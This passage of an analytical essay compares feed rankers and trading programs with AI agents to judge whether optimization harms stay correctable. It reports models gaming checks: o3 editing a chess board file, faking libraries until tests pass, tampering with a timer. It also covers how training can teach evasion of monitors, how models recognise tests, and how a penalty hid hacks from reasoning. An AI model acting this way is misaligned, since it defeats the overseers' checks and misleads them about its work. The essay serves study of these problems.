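3. The algorithm represents a person only as a history of clicks, so nothing in the score counts against changing them.
4. An algorithm that knew more about human psychology would be better at changing people.
5. People can't specify what they want completely and correctly, so general-purpose machines with fixed objectives will have similar gaps.

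Russell concludes that more capable machines of this kind would do more harm, as he said of feeds ("the better the AI, the worse the outcome"), and that they might act in advance to stop people from interfering.

Russell calls the evidence on feeds suggestive but not conclusive, because the companies keep the data to themselves. He relies partly on mathematical models. A Berkeley team that included him found that certain recommender systems shift users' preferences in potentially harmful ways, according to a summary by CITRIS, a University of California research institute. The team also proposed a way for companies to choose algorithms that keep changes in a person's preferences closer to what would happen naturally.

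The first step doesn't fit most of the feeds in the record. Facebook and Twitter mostly ranked posts by the immediate reactions they expected, and a ranker that does this can't plan to change users. YouTube's reinforcement learning came closer, since it optimized for viewing over the next few hours. The second step is hard to test because an extreme post may rank first simply by getting clicks today, so the feed would look the same whether or not it was making people more predictable. The experiment on X found that ranking changed people's opinions and whom they followed, but it didn't measure whether their clicks became easier to predict.

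The fifth step is better supported, since every operator in the record left something important out of its proxy. But it doesn't depend on Russell's account of feeds being right.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued more broadly in *What failure looks like* (2019) that trial and error is hard to use when nobody can quickly measure success. For example, it can find messages that get a person to vote for a candidate, but it can't easily help that person work out whether they should.

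1. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, but only for goals that people can measure over short periods.
2. Companies and governments will therefore get better at raising proxies, such as profit or a low number of complaints, than at serving the goals behind them.
3. For a while, people will notice the problems and patch the proxies.
4. Eventually the systems will become too complex for people to patch without automated help, and that help will also pursue something measurable.

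Christiano concludes that human intentions would gradually lose their influence over society, perhaps without any moment when people agreed that something had gone wrong. A police force that aimed to reduce complaints, for example, could suppress them and hide its failures. In a later interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers. Reversing that decision could become impossible, because almost everyone doing the work would oppose it.

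*What failure looks like* describes a second danger, AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them gain it. Past rankers and trading programs provide no evidence about this danger, because none of them understood the world well enough to attempt this strategy.

The record fits Christiano's first three steps well. Facebook, YouTube, Google and Bing all changed their measures after finding problems. But someone who thinks patching will always work would have predicted the same thing. The two views differ on the fourth step, which these systems barely tested. Facebook's staff understood the problem with its downstream model well enough to propose a fix, but the company kept the model for most subjects because its managers didn't want to accept the tradeoff.

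### The case that harms stay correctable

Princeton's Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the opposing reading in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument also has four main steps.

1. AI affects society mainly once organizations deploy it, and they are slow to adopt new methods where mistakes are costly.
2. A system has to prove itself on small decisions before anyone trusts it with large ones.
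3. Companies lose money when they control AI badly, and regulators can step in where this isn't enough.
4. Many controls work whatever the AI's goals are, including monitoring, limited permissions and circuit breakers.

They conclude that people can remain in control and that catastrophic misalignment is a speculative risk. By "speculative" they mean that we don't yet know whether the true risk is above zero, and that more research could settle it.

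They support the first step with their own list of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as assessing the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most of these uses relied on decades-old statistical methods. For the second step, they imagine a robot sent to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible. They argue that if it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do.

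The Flash Crash is one of their examples of the third step, because it led to new limits on trading. Self-driving cars are another. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its license, while Waymo, which had a more cautious reputation, took the lead.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media is their hardest case. Market forces arguably failed to make feeds serve the public, and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think one reason is that investigators can usually trace a car crash to a faulty product, while researchers still dispute what feeds do to society. They expect some future uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble feeds. This is a large concession, because the harms that lasted in the historical record were the ones that were hard to trace.

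The second step has a similar weakness. YouTube also came to trust its rankers in stages, as they raised watch time in one test after another. A system that passes small tests can be trusted only in the respects those tests measure. Kapoor and Narayanan have since co-written a paper on this problem that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center (2026)).

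Kapoor and Narayanan's later writing puts more weight on recovering from harm than on predicting it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) argues that AI's social effects are so hard to foresee that policymakers will have to react nimbly instead of trying to prevent all harm. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an essay mostly about misuse, they call for more spending on resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. They concede that governments have done too little of this, and that the US federal government isn't known for the coordination it requires. They also point out that slow adoption of AI by organizations doesn't delay attackers. Correction was possible in most of the historical cases, but the people who could have acted often waited years.

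### How agents differ from rankers and trading programs

Both arguments assume that agents will resemble older optimizers in the ways that matter. Agents differ from those optimizers in at least six ways, and the differences don't all support the same conclusion.

An agent has a much wider **range of actions** than a feed algorithm, which can only decide which posts to show and in what order. An agent may be able to edit files, run programs and spend money. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes how researchers at Palisade Research told OpenAI's o3 to win a chess game against a program it couldn't beat, and o3 edited the file that stored the board. A feed algorithm had no comparable way to rewrite its own click counts. An agent's wider range of actions makes serious harm more likely. Operators can reduce that risk by giving an agent only the permissions it needs,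 but this also makes it less useful.

**Planning** could make harm worse, but only if agents do it well. Most rankers chose one page of results at a time, while an agent can take hundreds of steps toward a goal and accept a loss now for a gain later. Long plans can also go wrong at more points. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a boat in a racing game that learned to circle forever, hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. They expect real-world agents trained to pursue one objective over a long period to be more ineffective than dangerous. This is less reassuring as agents get better at long tasks, which they have been doing.

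A system that can **recognize a test** is harder to correct. The sell program in the Flash Crash could not recognize a test and change its behavior. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* (2025) reports that recent language models often reason about how developers will evaluate them. If a model behaves better whenever it recognizes a test, passing small tests is a poor reason to trust it with larger decisions.

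Penalties can make this worse. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) argues that if a monitor misses some violations, more training can make an agent better at evading it and therefore less safe. Suppose that an agent earns 10 points for breaking a rule and 4 for honest work, and loses 20 if it is caught. If the monitor catches half of all violations, breaking the rule earns 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0 points on average, which is less than honest work earns. If the agent learns to get caught only 10% of the time, breaking the rule earns 8 points on average, twice as much as honest work.

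Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem. They note that developers can examine a model's internals and use AI to help detect deception. Outsiders studying Facebook's feed had nothing like this access. It is an advantage as long as the detectors improve as quickly as the models.

A language model's objectives come from training instead of a written formula. Facebook's engineers could look up how many points a comment was worth and change the number. To change a language model's objectives, developers usually have to train it further, and they can't look up the result. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, reports evidence that shortcuts learned on one task can spread to others and develop into deception, and that some of this behavior survives later safety training. Training can also teach a model qualities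 that are hard to put in a formula, such as relevance and politeness. Training may therefore make the initial objective better but repairs less certain.

Copying a model can spread both flaws and fixes. An operator can run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same flaws. The quant funds of 2007 got into trouble because they held similar stocks, and identical agents could behave even more alike. But a developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace every copy at once. It can't replace the copies of an open-weight model that other people have downloaded. Kapoor and Narayanan describe open-weight models as only months behind the most capable closed ones.

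The best reason to expect less misspecification in general-purpose agents is that developers can instruct them in ordinary language. Facebook couldn't tell its ranker to avoid posts that start fights, so it had to find a measurable signal, such as angry reactions, and adjust its weight. A developer can give an agent that instruction directly. The agent will also usually understand much that the developer left unsaid, such as that it shouldn't steal paperclips when asked to fetch them quickly. But an agent may understand an instruction and still not follow it. The 2025 essay on reward hacking argues that models probably know people would disapprove of their hacks.

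Russell's remedy depends on this kind of communication. He proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want and keep learning from what people do and say. Under certain assumptions, such a machine never does worse by letting people switch it off.

Suppose a machine estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the machine lets the user decide, and the user always stops a bad plan and allows a good one, the average rises to 6. Letting the user decide would add nothing if the estimated chance of a good plan were 100%. It also adds nothing if the user decides wrongly 40% of the time, because the average then falls back to 2. People will probably make more such mistakes as agents take on tasks that are harder to check.

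### Has reward hacking grown with capability?

Experiments on language models provide more direct evidence than feeds do. An early one, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao and colleagues in 2022, used a reward model, which is a program that scores a language model's answers. They treated one large reward model as the true goal, trained others to imitate it, and then optimized language models against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the true score followed a simple formula:

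true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here, d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α is how quickly optimization raises the true score at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's flaws reduce that gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the true score is 0.8 when d is 1, peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, and returns to 0 when d is 5.

Larger reward models held up better under this pressure. The larger language model didn't overoptimize noticeably more than the smaller one, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. The damage in that experiment came from optimizing the proxy harder.

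By 2025 models were hacking in more elaborate ways. The essay on reward hacking describes an OpenAI model that had to repair code until it passed all its tests. After an error with a software library, the model replaced the library with a fake, then did the same with 19 other files until every test passed. In another test, o3 had to write a fast program. It copied the reference answer, called this a "cheating route" in a comment, and later tampered with the timer. According to the essay, many of these hacks would have been too difficult for any model from before 2024, even if it had tried.

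How often a model hacks depends heavily on the task. METR, an independent evaluator, found that o3 attempted reward hacking in 1–2% of its runs on two sets of tasks. In the chess experiment, o3 hacked in 88% of its runs. It never won a game fairly, so cheating was its only way to reach the goal. o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, attempted hacks in 36% of its 123 chess runs. The increase from o1-preview to o3 fits the idea that reward hacking grows with capability, but the two models were also trained differently.

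More recent results suggest the opposite. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. "SpecBench" and "Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning" also found less hacking in stronger or larger models. Hacking may have risen when models first became able to do it, then fallen as developers worked on the problem. These comparisons can't separate the effect of greater capability from that of better training.

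Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that hacking gets worse as models improve. Their explanation, the proxy compression hypothesis, is that a simple score can't represent everything people want, so very different behaviors can get the same score. If a checker examines only the final answer, for instance, a valid proof and a made-up one score equally well, and stronger optimization will find whichever is easier to produce. They expect models to progress from flattery and padded answers to manipulating judges and tampering with tests.

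Both claims could be true, because one is about how often models hack and the other is about how serious the hacks are. A model that cheats on one task in 1,000 by disabling a security check could do more harm than one that pads every tenth answer. None of these studies measures total harm.

Developers also have good commercial reasons to reduce cheating that users notice. The essay on reward hacking points out that it makes models less useful and holds back further training. The recent fall would fit the earlier pattern of companies first fixing the problems that cost them money, and it might not extend to harms to other people.

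### Random mistakes and wrong goals

An agent can also do damage without pursuing any consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally gave models each task at least 30 times to see whether they kept making the same mistake. They call consistent error bias and inconsistent error variance:

error = bias² + variance

They define incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an incoherence of 0, and one whose mistakes follow no pattern has an incoherence close to 1.

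Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family on programming and on questions about science and safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the less consistent their errors became. Even on the same question, attempts that ran longer than usual were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent.

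Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than smaller ones. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect the failures of advanced AI on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This counts against the part of Russell's argument that requires an agent to carry out a long plan competently, at least for models like these, though newer models have since surpassed them.

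The result is much less reassuring about misspecification. Hägele and colleagues believe the objectives were not meaningfully misspecified, because the tasks had clear correct answers. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and that objective's departure from what the developers intended. They worry that the second would dominate as models improved.

Suppose a model departs from its objective by 5, the objective departs from the intended one by another 2, and the variance is 11. The error is (5 + 2)² + 11 = 60. If a more capable model reduces the first number to 0 and the variance to 1, the error falls to 2² + 1 = 5, and the bad objective causes four-fifths of it. Total error falls sharply, so this example doesn't predict that harm will grow. But the remaining errors are harder to catch. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduces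 variance but not bias, so running the model again won't expose a bad objective.

### A penalty that hid the problem

Developers can look for reward hacking by reading the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning in one training run. They cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

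Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), found that terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the model's reasoning during training. But signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common, and the share of hacks it used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

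In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, so the figures don't show how often Gemini hacks.

Fixes to older systems also had side effects, but usually because people adapted. Publishers found new kinds of headlines, and spammers moved to new websites. In Google's run, training changed the model's behavior and made the problem harder to see, without any outsider trying to get around the penalty.

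### Which lessons carry over to agents

Short tests can also mislead developers of AI agents. Bing's bug and Google's extra ads both looked good at first because the tests measured a flawed proxy, and a test of an agent can have the same flaw. Google's training run also shows that a warning sign can stop working once a model is trained against it. Developers therefore need some checks that they never train against. Similarly, Google's data on blocked sites was a better check on Panda before it became part of the ranking.

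Companies will probably also keep giving priority to problems that lose them customers. This pattern came from their incentives, not from anything special about rankers, and some of the same companies now build agents. A programmer who catches an agent faking test results will complain or switch to a competitor, but someone whose data leaks because of an agent they have never used can do neither. Liability and outside regulation could change these priorities, as they did for housing ads.

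The older systems showed no clear link between capability and harm, but we can't assume the same of agents. Rankers mostly got better at choosing from the same kinds of options, while agents gain new options as they improve. In simulations by Pan and colleagues, harm sometimes jumped when larger agents discovered a new kind of behavior. Feeds have gone many years without such a jump, but that is weak evidence about systems that can rewrite their own tests.

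The record on feeds also doesn't justify concluding that capable agents will cause a catastrophe. It doesn't confirm that feeds made people more predictable, and an agent that understands ordinary instructions may start out much closer to what people want than a feed does. Russell's general argument about incomplete objectives could still be right, but it has to be judged on its own reasoning and on evidence from agents.

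It is no safer to infer from operators' success in repairing rankers that developers will always be able to repair agents. YouTube's engineers didn't have to worry that their ranker would recognize a test, and people who understood the system made the repairs. If agents take over more of the monitoring and repair, Christiano's fourth step will become much more relevant. Controls that don't depend on the agent's goals are safer to rely on. The five-second pause in the Flash Crash worked without anyone needing to know why prices were falling, and a limit on an agent's permissions can work the same way.

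Fast recovery is harder to count on with general-purpose agents. Exchanges could cancel the worst trades of the Flash Crash because they had complete records and authority over everyone who had traded. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making an agent's actions reversible where possible, which would give its operator some of the same protection. This wouldn't help with actions that can't be undone, such as publishing a stolen medical record.
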